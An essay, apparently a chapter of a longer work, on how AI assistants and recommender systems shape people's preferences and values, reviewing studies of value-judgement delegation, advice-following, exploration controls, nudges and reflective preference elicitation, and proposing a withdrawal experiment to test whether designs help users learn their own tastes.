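Kanwal and Tran argue that AI developers should stop treating people's preferences as fixed targets, because systems that structure people's choices inevitably shape what those people come to want. They think alignment (making AI do what people want or would endorse) should mean governing that influence over time, so that people's values develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection.

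This describes the accountant's situation better than a search for hidden preferences does. But endorsement on reflection is a weak safeguard if the assistant also influences the reflection. If it spends a year encouraging her to care about status, she may sincerely endorse caring about status. Franklin and colleagues borrow a standard from the philosopher Ben Colburn that avoids part of this problem by looking at how the value formed. Colburn objects to influences that work without a person's awareness, because they keep her from understanding why she wants something. Learning and deliberate self-change pass his test. An assistant that silently leaves out teaching jobs would seem to fail it, even if the accountant ends up happy in finance. An assistant could pass if it argued for finance openly.

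### Asking an assistant what matters

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how people involve assistants in their value judgements. The researchers hold that values are "something that each person must discover for themselves", so an assistant that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering the user, however good its intentions. They call a value judgement distorted if it isn't true to the person's own values, and say there is *potential* for distortion when a user delegates moral judgements, or her understanding of her own values, to an assistant.

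The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading any themselves. A conversation had moderate potential for value judgement distortion if the user regularly relied on Claude for value judgements, such as whether she was a good person, and severe potential if she did so systematically, for example by saying that she trusted only its ethical guidance. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude and employed two of the study's four authors, the potential was moderate in about 1 conversation in 210 and severe in about 1 in 2,100.

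These are rates of potential harm. The researchers looked for signs that someone had made a value judgement that wasn't their own, such as later regret, and found none in the 1.5 million conversations. That isn't very reassuring, because such signs would appear only if the person recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. The accountant might not realise until she is 45 that she took the wrong advice about what mattered to her. But many people whose conversations had severe potential for harm may have lost nothing. Someone who asks Claude whether her boyfriend treats her badly might otherwise have asked a friend, who might have been just as definite and less fair.

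The risk also depends on the topic. The researchers counted conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's value judgements, beliefs about reality, or actions. These made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (Anthropic's summary gives 9.5%), but less than 1% of those about education and career. By this measure, the accountant's question is fairly safe. But the researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could miss a user who gradually hands over her decisions across four years of ordinary questions.

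In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Those with signs that a user had actually made a distorted value judgement got a lower share, but the signs often included regret, so the measure partly selects for low ratings. Users may have liked getting a clear answer, so the ratings don't show that people prefer to give up their own judgement. But a company that trained an assistant to maximise such ratings could still encourage them to do so.

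A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as distortion. Anthropic gives the example of someone thinking of leaving a job who, after talking to Claude, begins to weigh pay and titles above values she actually holds, such as creative fulfilment. But suppose she has always said that creativity matters most to her, and the conversation makes her notice that she has turned down every creative job for one with a better pension. She may have learned that she values security more than she admitted. To call the change a distortion, the researchers would have to know what she valued beforehand, and if she constructs her values, there may be no fact about what she valued then.

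Much of what the study measured also differs from serving known preferences. An assistant that tells a user what to value replaces her judgement, whereas the accountant's assistant defers to her record. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a report led by Google DeepMind, treats both as threats to self-actualisation, meaning a person's ability to pursue a life she finds fulfilling. It warns that small changes in behaviour can add up until someone loses control of where her life is going, and that it can be hard to tell whether a system is learning her preferences or steering them. It also warns that people who rely heavily on assistants for important choices may trust themselves less and explore fewer of their own aspirations. This last warning is very close to the worry about lost discovery, but it is a prediction, and the report doesn't measure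 how often it comes true.

### Options and reasons she would not have met

An assistant can also introduce people to options and reasons they would never have found. The accountant may know nobody who teaches. If an assistant mentions a scheme for people changing careers, gives her the best arguments for and against it, and helps her arrange a day in a school, she has more opportunity to find out what she values than she had alone. In Mill's terms, she has a bigger warehouse to choose from. This matters most to people in small or strict communities, who may have no one else to ask.

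People do act on what assistants suggest. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The rate was 73.0% for health and 64.8% for careers. When the chatbot had personal information about the user, the overall rate rose from 73.6% to 77.7%.

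Following advice is often a way of trying something. People were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. This is encouraging if surprising advice tends to be about things they hadn't considered. But the researchers didn't control how surprising the advice was, so people who were already eager for a change may have noticed more surprises and acted on more of them. People also reported their own behaviour, and "following advice" could mean anything from going for a walk to quitting a job.

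Luettgau and colleagues found that the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with chatting about hobbies. This is little evidence either way about whether people discovered what they value, because a person who learns that she cares about something her job doesn't offer may feel worse for months. The researchers didn't ask people whether they understood their own values better, which is what matters here.

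A smaller study, *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), came closer to addressing this question. Twenty people chatted with a friendly bot for about a month, then saw a map of the topics they had discussed and a profile of their values inferred by an AI model. One participant said the map "made connections that I didn't realize could be made". Another objected that if he kept talking about his job, the AI's picture of him would be all about his job. The inferred profiles moderately matched people's own answers to a values questionnaire, but overestimated how much people valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition.

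An assistant with that bias might steer the accountant towards freelance work when she would rather stay near her parents. Or the profile might be right and her own answers wrong, since people don't always know their values. The researchers asked participants whether such mismatches revealed a blind spot of their own or a limitation of the AI, but they could answer only from what they already believed about themselves. The accountant could learn more by taking a freelance contract for three months to see whether she missed home.

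The reply therefore succeeds against the claim that assistants in general narrow what people can discover. It is weaker against an assistant that mainly supplies what a person's record predicts, because that assistant is unlikely to suggest teaching to an accountant who has never asked about it. Even a better assistant can give her only the option and the reasons. Those may be enough for her to learn whether she cares about education, but she will have to spend some time in a classroom to learn whether she wants to spend her working life there.

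## Design choices that protect learning

The accountant would learn more from a week in a classroom than from her assistant, but she may never spend one there unless something prompts her. Designers have proposed several ways for recommenders and assistants to provide such prompts, some by offering unfamiliar things and others by helping people think through what they want. Researchers who tested these designs mostly measured what people accepted or played, not how well people came to know their own preferences.

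### Trials that grow rarer

A music service could schedule trials in which it plays the listener something unfamiliar and she finds out how much she likes it. Between trials, it would play her favourites, including anything new that she loved. The assistive bandit gives some reason to expect this to work, since in that model a robot that runs such trials less and less often still eventually corrects its user's mistakes.

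Suppose the service plays the folk listener an unfamiliar style on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. She gets 19 of these evenings in the first year, 8 in the second and 6 in the third. If folk is worth 6 points an evening and the unfamiliar styles average 4, she loses 38 points in the first year. If she discovers that qawwali is worth 8 to her, she makes up the loss in 19 evenings of qawwali. Otherwise, if she discovers nothing she likes more than folk, she never makes it up and loses another 16 points in the second year.

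The best evidence from a real platform comes from the sleep-reminder campaign. It seems to have changed people's viewing for weeks, but nobody asked the viewers what they had learned.

A scheduled trial can also end too early. When researchers at Spotify looked for ways to move listeners beyond their past tastes, they treated a skipped track as a sign of dissatisfaction. By that standard, the folk listener could end her trial of qawwali in 30 seconds, even if she would have come to love it by the fifth evening. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz point out in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) that a service can't observe enjoyment directly, and some services have begun to survey users about it. YouTube, for example, asks viewers how satisfied they were with videos they have watched, but their answers don't show whether they are also learning about themselves.

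### Whose learning a trial serves

Platforms already run their own trials, usually with bandit methods that show people new items to improve predictions. Boutilier and colleagues at Google Research note that showing one person an unfamiliar item may be valuable largely because it improves predictions for other people. The person shown the item still puts up with the drawbacks, such as a worse song or a moment's annoyance.

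Suppose 10,000 folk fans have already tried qawwali and one in ten loved it. Playing it to one more folk fan would hardly change the service's estimate for the group, but it could show her whether she loves it. Playing her a folk singer whom nobody has heard yet would give the service a lot of new information but teach her little about her own taste, because she already knows she likes folk. If the service chooses trials mainly to improve its predictions for everyone, it will play her the new folk singer.

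Streaming companies mostly support discovery in the hope that people will enjoy the service more and stay longer. This aim is often compatible with self-knowledge, since a listener who discovers qawwali has a new reason to keep her subscription. But she might also learn her taste so well that she cancels it and buys a few records, which anyone who judged the design by retention would count as a failure.

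Boutilier and colleagues argue that most recommenders choose each item for its immediate appeal, which sacrifices value that would build up over many sessions, such as when someone is trying to broaden her musical appreciation. They also recognise that people may know too little about what is available to have fully formed preferences. But they want platforms to increase the long-term benefit to everyone who uses them, including musicians and sellers, so a person's knowledge of her own taste would count only as far as it contributed to that benefit.

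### Separating what usually comes together

A trial teaches more if the person can tell what she liked about it. In the model by Della Lena and colleagues, a listener learns her taste for singing and for drumming much faster if she sometimes hears them apart than if she always hears them together. Similarly, the accountant may think she dislikes accountancy when she really dislikes her firm. She could find out by working at a different firm for three months, or by doing a charity's books one evening a week.

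The more ingredients there are to separate, the more tracks the listener needs to hear. In the earlier illustration, five unaccompanied songs and five drum solos gave her a good idea of both tastes. To learn her tastes for eight ingredients equally well, she would need 40 tracks, and many people would enjoy a drum solo less than a song. A mixture can teach her about several ingredients at once, but the service has to work out a new mixture after each track.

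The evidence is still only theoretical, and this approach risks splitting up something that people value as a whole. Someone might find the hand-clapping and the singing in qawwali boring separately but love them together. Della Lena and colleagues extend their model to cover such combinations, but each combination then becomes another thing to learn.

A company may not want its customers to learn their own tastes faster. Della Lena and colleagues consider a monopolist that doesn't know a customer's tastes and has to sell her the same mixture twice. It earns most from the combination she has met most often if it expects her to be disappointed on average, and from breaking that combination up if it expects her to be pleasantly surprised. So a company that expects its products to disappoint has a reason to keep people from learning what they think of them. Della Lena and colleagues conclude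 that effective regulation may have to cover what platforms expose people to, as well as prices and market shares.

### A dial for exploration

A service could let people choose how much they explore. *Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) describes a film recommender with such a control. The recommender groups films by their descriptions and finds the three most common groups in a user's recent viewing. The user then sets what share of the list comes from the other groups. At two thirds, a list of ten has six films from the other groups and four from the familiar ones.

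Bianchi created 300 simulated users from real film ratings and offered each one a list with exploration and a list without it. The table gives the share of these users who preferred the exploratory list.

| Films in the user's history | Lists of 5 films | Lists of 10 films |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.3% | 37.7% |
| 50 | 72.7% | 60.8% |

Bianchi suggests that exploration works better with a long history because the system can then distinguish a person's habits from the areas she hasn't explored. But the study used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, in place of people. It read each history and chose between the lists, after Bianchi told it to consider which one better matched its tastes and had more films it would actually watch. A model that has just read fifty titles may choose the more varied list for reasons unrelated to how viewers feel.

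The exploratory films may not have been very unfamiliar either, because the system counts every group outside the top three as exploration, even one that the user has watched ten films from. Both lists were also poor matches. With long histories and lists of ten, only 2% of the exploratory lists contained a film that the real person behind the ratings had rated highly, compared with 80% of lists from a standard recommender. The figure was only 3% with exploration switched off, so exploration wasn't the main reason. The system picks films at random within each group, and Bianchi presents it as an addition to a better recommender.

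Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, gave real Spotify users a similar control and asked them to explore an unfamiliar genre of their choice over six weeks. A slider moved their playlist between the genre's most typical songs and the songs in it closest to their existing taste. People tried various positions and ended up, on average, slightly towards the personal side of the middle. They also used the slider less with each session, perhaps because they had found a setting they liked.

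So people will use a dial, at least when researchers pay them to take part. But the people with the most to discover may have the least reason to turn it up. In the fruit game, players kept underrating the fruits they hadn't tried. A listener who is equally pessimistic about unfamiliar music will set the dial to zero and think she chose well.

### Do nudges last?

A nudge is a way of presenting options that makes one choice more likely without removing the others. Liang and Willemsen tested two nudges in the same study. They randomly gave people a first playlist that was either mostly typical of the new genre or mostly personalized. From the second session on, they also showed some people where their previous playlists fell relative to the genre and their own taste. In all, 338 people completed at least two of the four sessions, and 251 completed all four.

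People whose first playlist was more typical of the genre also chose a more typical one in the second session, but this effect faded afterwards. Showing people their earlier positions had little effect on how far they explored. The proportion who played their playlist at least twice fell from 86% after the first session to 55% after the third.

By the end, the songs people played most on Spotify had moved slightly closer to the genre they were exploring. Liang and Willemsen measured the distance using four features, such as energy and danceability, and it fell by 0.034 on average. This isn't strong evidence of a new taste, because they had asked people to listen to the playlists, which could account for some of the change, and had no comparison group without the tool. The shift was larger for people who had started with the more typical playlist. Since people were randomly assigned their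 starting playlist, this is better evidence that the nudge had some effect on listening, even after the groups had stopped setting their sliders differently.

When people in the study explored a genre far from their usual taste, they found the playlist typical of the genre more satisfying and helpful than the personalized one. So a service that introduces the folk listener to qawwali should probably play her some of the most characteristic recordings, rather than the few that sound most like folk.

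Nudges can also make people less happy with what they choose. In early 2022, 1,064 users of a Brazilian book-recommendation site chose from lists of 24 books, in which genres they liked alternated with genres they hadn't selected. For about half of the users, the researchers added labels such as "Recommended by Stephen King" to the books from unselected genres. These books made up about 36% of choices with the labels and 30% without them. But people who saw the labels took longer to choose, about five and a half minutes compared with just over four. They were also slightly less satisfied with their choices and slightly less inclined to read the books, which they would have to do to learn whether they liked them.

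One label showed how many people had recently chosen the book, a number the researchers had invented. A real service that did this might get people to try more books, but it would be deceiving them, and they would have good reason to distrust its next suggestion.

### Recommenders for self-actualization

In 2016, Bart Knijnenburg and colleagues proposed recommenders for self-actualization, designed to help people develop and understand their own tastes. Besides things a person will probably like, such a system could show her things it predicts she will hate and things for which it can't confidently predict her reaction. She can then check the system's model of her tastes against her own reactions.

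A list of predicted dislikes is a sensible response to the errors in the fruit game, because people rarely test a belief that they will dislike something. Suppose the service lists ten styles it expects the folk listener to hate, and it is right about nine. If she listens to each for three minutes, she spends half an hour and finds one style that neither she nor the service would have chosen. But many people will read "things you will hate" as a warning, and the list will help only those curious enough to ignore the warning.

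*Testing a Recommender System for Self-Actualization* takes up the idea, starting from the complaint that predicting what people want from their past behavior shuts each of them in an isolated universe of information. In *Reading News with a Purpose*, Sullivan, Bountouridis and colleagues apply it to news by explaining to readers how a recommender has profiled them. A reader who learns that nine tenths of her articles are about politics may decide to read more about science. The profile can show her what she hasn't read, but she will have to read some science to find out whether she enjoys it.

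### Conversations that help people revise their views

Asking people questions may help them discover their values more than giving them more options to try. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that asks such questions in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. A person looks at several very different examples of how an AI agent might behave and explains whether each one shows a value such as respectfulness. A language model then guesses which features she is judging by and suggests others she could consider. She replies, and can go back and change her earlier answers.

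The system then asks her about the case it is least sure of. It measures its uncertainty as

U = 1 − |p − q|

where p is the probability it gives to "respectful" and q is the probability it gives to "disrespectful". If it gives one case 90% and 10%, U is 0.2. If it gives another 55% and 45%, U is 0.9, so it asks about the second.

In the first of two studies, 21 people from the University of Waterloo judged how respectfully a simulated farm worker behaved while picking apples near its neighbours' orchards. In the second, 9 people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk. Everyone then judged 50 more cases, and Blair and colleagues checked how well the system predicted a sample of these judgements. It got 68% right in the first study (giving equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases) and 65% in the second. A version with no reflective conversation got 59% and 53%, though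 the difference in the second study was only borderline significant.

People disagreed a lot about what respect meant. One person considered only whether the worker stayed on its own land, while three others each used seven criteria. Some said the examples and the model's suggestions had changed their definitions. But only 7 of the 21 people in the first study, and 1 of the 9 in the second, went back and revised their answers.

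The conversations averaged about 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second. That is a lot of time to spend choosing a film but very little for choosing a career. The accountant could use such a conversation to find out whether she objects to her salary, her hours or the purpose of her work.

However, the scores measure what the *system* learned. The reflective version had more of people's own words, so it might have predicted their judgements better even if they had learned nothing about themselves. In the second study, a simple neural network trained on 30 of a person's own judgements got 79% right without any conversation. A better test of whether people learned about themselves would have them judge the same cases before and after the conversation, and check whether their later answers were more consistent.

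The suggestions might also influence what people say they value. If one suggestion is that a respectful worker would pick up litter first, someone who had never cared about litter may agree because it sounds reasonable. To check for this, the designers could vary the suggestions at random and see how much people's final definitions depended on them.

### Saying what the assistant assumed

An agent that buys the folk listener a concert ticket could add two sentences: "I chose folk because you usually do. There was also a qawwali concert for the same price." She would then know that the agent had assumed a preference, and she would have an alternative to compare with the folk concert. This would partly answer Colburn's objection to influences that people aren't aware of.

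The agent can't explain every assumption without becoming tiresome. Boutilier and colleagues describe deciding whether to ask a question by comparing how much the answer would improve the recommendation with how much trouble the question would cause. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the listener wants the cheaper seat. A mistake would leave her 10 points worse off, and a question would irritate her by half a point. Asking prevents an average loss of 1 point, so the agent should ask. If it is 97% sure, asking prevents an average loss of only 0.3 points, which is less than the irritation, so it should buy the ticket and mention what it assumed.

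This calculation leaves out what she might learn by answering. She may never have thought about whether a seat near the stage is worth another £20. To protect her learning, the agent should ask somewhat more often than the calculation alone would justify, particularly when a choice is new to her or hard to reverse.

The evidence for this design is indirect. In Cahyono's tests, assistants that admitted to leaving things out still didn't restore most of them. Telling her only that "other concerts are available" would be honest but nearly useless, so the agent should name at least one real alternative. That alternative should differ from her usual choice, since a list of five folk singers would seem to offer a choice but teach her very little. She may still not read any of it, because people delegate partly to avoid comparing options, and someone who has asked an agent to buy a ticket may look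 only at the time and the price.

### Who decides what is worth trying

Participants in Liang and Willemsen's study chose a genre for themselves, but only from a list of 13. The list ran from avant-garde to R&B and had no entry for qawwali or any other South Asian music. Whoever writes such a list decides a good deal about what people can discover.

This opens the designs to a charge of paternalism, of steering people for their own good without being asked. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) describes the problem in recommenders meant to change behaviour. These systems have to predict what people *should* choose to become, for example, healthier or more culturally aware, and nobody can infer that from what people choose now. If a designer played qawwali to the folk listener to make her more cultured, she could reasonably object that she had only asked for music.

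Defenders of these designs can argue that a service can choose trials for what the person would learn from them. It can look for styles that she is unsure about and that people with similar tastes disagree on, without taking a view on which she ought to like. This is a better defence than saying that every recommender steers people because something has to come first on the list, which is true but doesn't justify steering them towards whatever the designer admires.

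A service still has to judge which trials to offer. It shouldn't offer a gambling app to someone who has never gambled, even though the trial might be very informative. A trial can also change what someone wants, as it did for Bob and his conspiracy theories. When a trial concerns someone's values, it matters even more that they agree to it beforehand. Mill wanted people to be free to make experiments in living, which is very different from a company running experiments on them.

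Exploration is also riskier for some choices and some people than for others. A bad song wastes three minutes, but a bad concert might use up someone's entertainment budget for the month. According to the theory of preference discovery, people with less money already have more reason to avoid trying things, so a design that simply adds trials would burden them most. A company could cover some of the cost by offering short samples or refunds.

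Many people would rather have convenience than exploration. A man with a newborn baby may want the same calm playlist every night, and it would be silly to interrupt it with something he might hate. Convenience in one part of life can also leave time for exploration in another. An accountant who lets an assistant plan her meals may have an evening free each week to help in a school.

By default, a music service could replace one in twenty of the folk listener's songs with something unfamiliar, tell her it is doing so, and let her turn this off for an evening or for good. At three minutes a song, she would spend about three minutes of each hour on music she might not like. This would respect her wishes better than overriding her because she doesn't know what she is missing. That may be true of her, but people could say it about anyone, so it can't justify overriding her. Some people would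 turn the feature off at once, and they might be making a mistake, but they would know they had made a choice.

### Taking the system away

The same experiment could test all of these designs. Researchers would randomly assign people to use either an ordinary recommender or a design meant to protect learning. After several months, they would withdraw both systems and give everyone the same catalogue without recommendations. People would predict how much they would like a set of unfamiliar albums, then listen to them and rate them. They would then choose their own music for a few weeks and report how satisfied they were.

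The withdrawal is essential because, while a system is running, its information can make up for what the user doesn't know, as it did with the robot that arranged the desk. If a design has taught people about their own tastes, then after it is withdrawn they should predict their ratings more accurately and choose things they enjoy more.

Researchers would have to pick the albums at random, so that people couldn't avoid the ones they underrated. Comparing each person's predictions with other listeners' average rating would also help. Suppose the folk listener predicts 7 for an album and then gives it 8. If other listeners also averaged 8, she may only have noticed that it was a good album, but if they averaged 4, she knew something about her own taste.

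Researchers could measure how well people choose by their regret, which is the gap between their rating of the best option and their rating of the one they picked. They might offer the listener four albums, let her pick one, and then have her hear and rate all four. If she rates them 8, 6, 5 and 3 and had picked the 6, her regret is 2. The test measures whether she knows what she likes now, so researchers don't have to settle whether she discovered her taste for qawwali or acquired it during the study. If she has no settled preference, her ratings will probably vary from week to week, so the researchers should ask for some of them twice.

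Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo carried out part of such a test in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022). They recruited 110 people from Italy, Spain and Portugal who didn't know much about electronic music or particularly like it. For four weeks, the participants listened as usual. For the next four, they got a mix of electronic music every weekday, and one group's mixes were more varied than the other's. The mixes stopped for the last four weeks. Participants answered questions about electronic music at the start, every week while they were getting the mixes, and at the end.

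Porcaro and colleagues report that the recommendations made people more open to and curious about electronic music, and weakened both favourable and unfavourable preconceptions. Encouragingly, they looked for effects after the mixes had stopped. But someone can be willing to hear more electronic music and still be unable to tell which tracks she would enjoy, so openness isn't the same as self-knowledge. Both groups also got unfamiliar music, so the study didn't compare a design that protects learning with a service that mainly serves known preferences.

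A full test would need many more people. With about 55 in each group, researchers can reliably detect only differences of roughly half a standard deviation or more. To detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which would still be worth knowing, they would need almost 400 in each group. Large streaming companies could easily find that many volunteers, though they have little commercial reason to take the recommendations away.

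The test is harder to run for values. Researchers could randomly assign people considering a career change to different assistants, withdraw the assistants after six months, and have each person spend a week in an unfamiliar workplace. The accountant would predict how worthwhile she would find a week in a school, then report how it went. But even an accurate prediction about one week wouldn't show that she knew whether teaching would still matter to her ten years later, so the researchers would have to keep asking her for much longer than twelve weeks.
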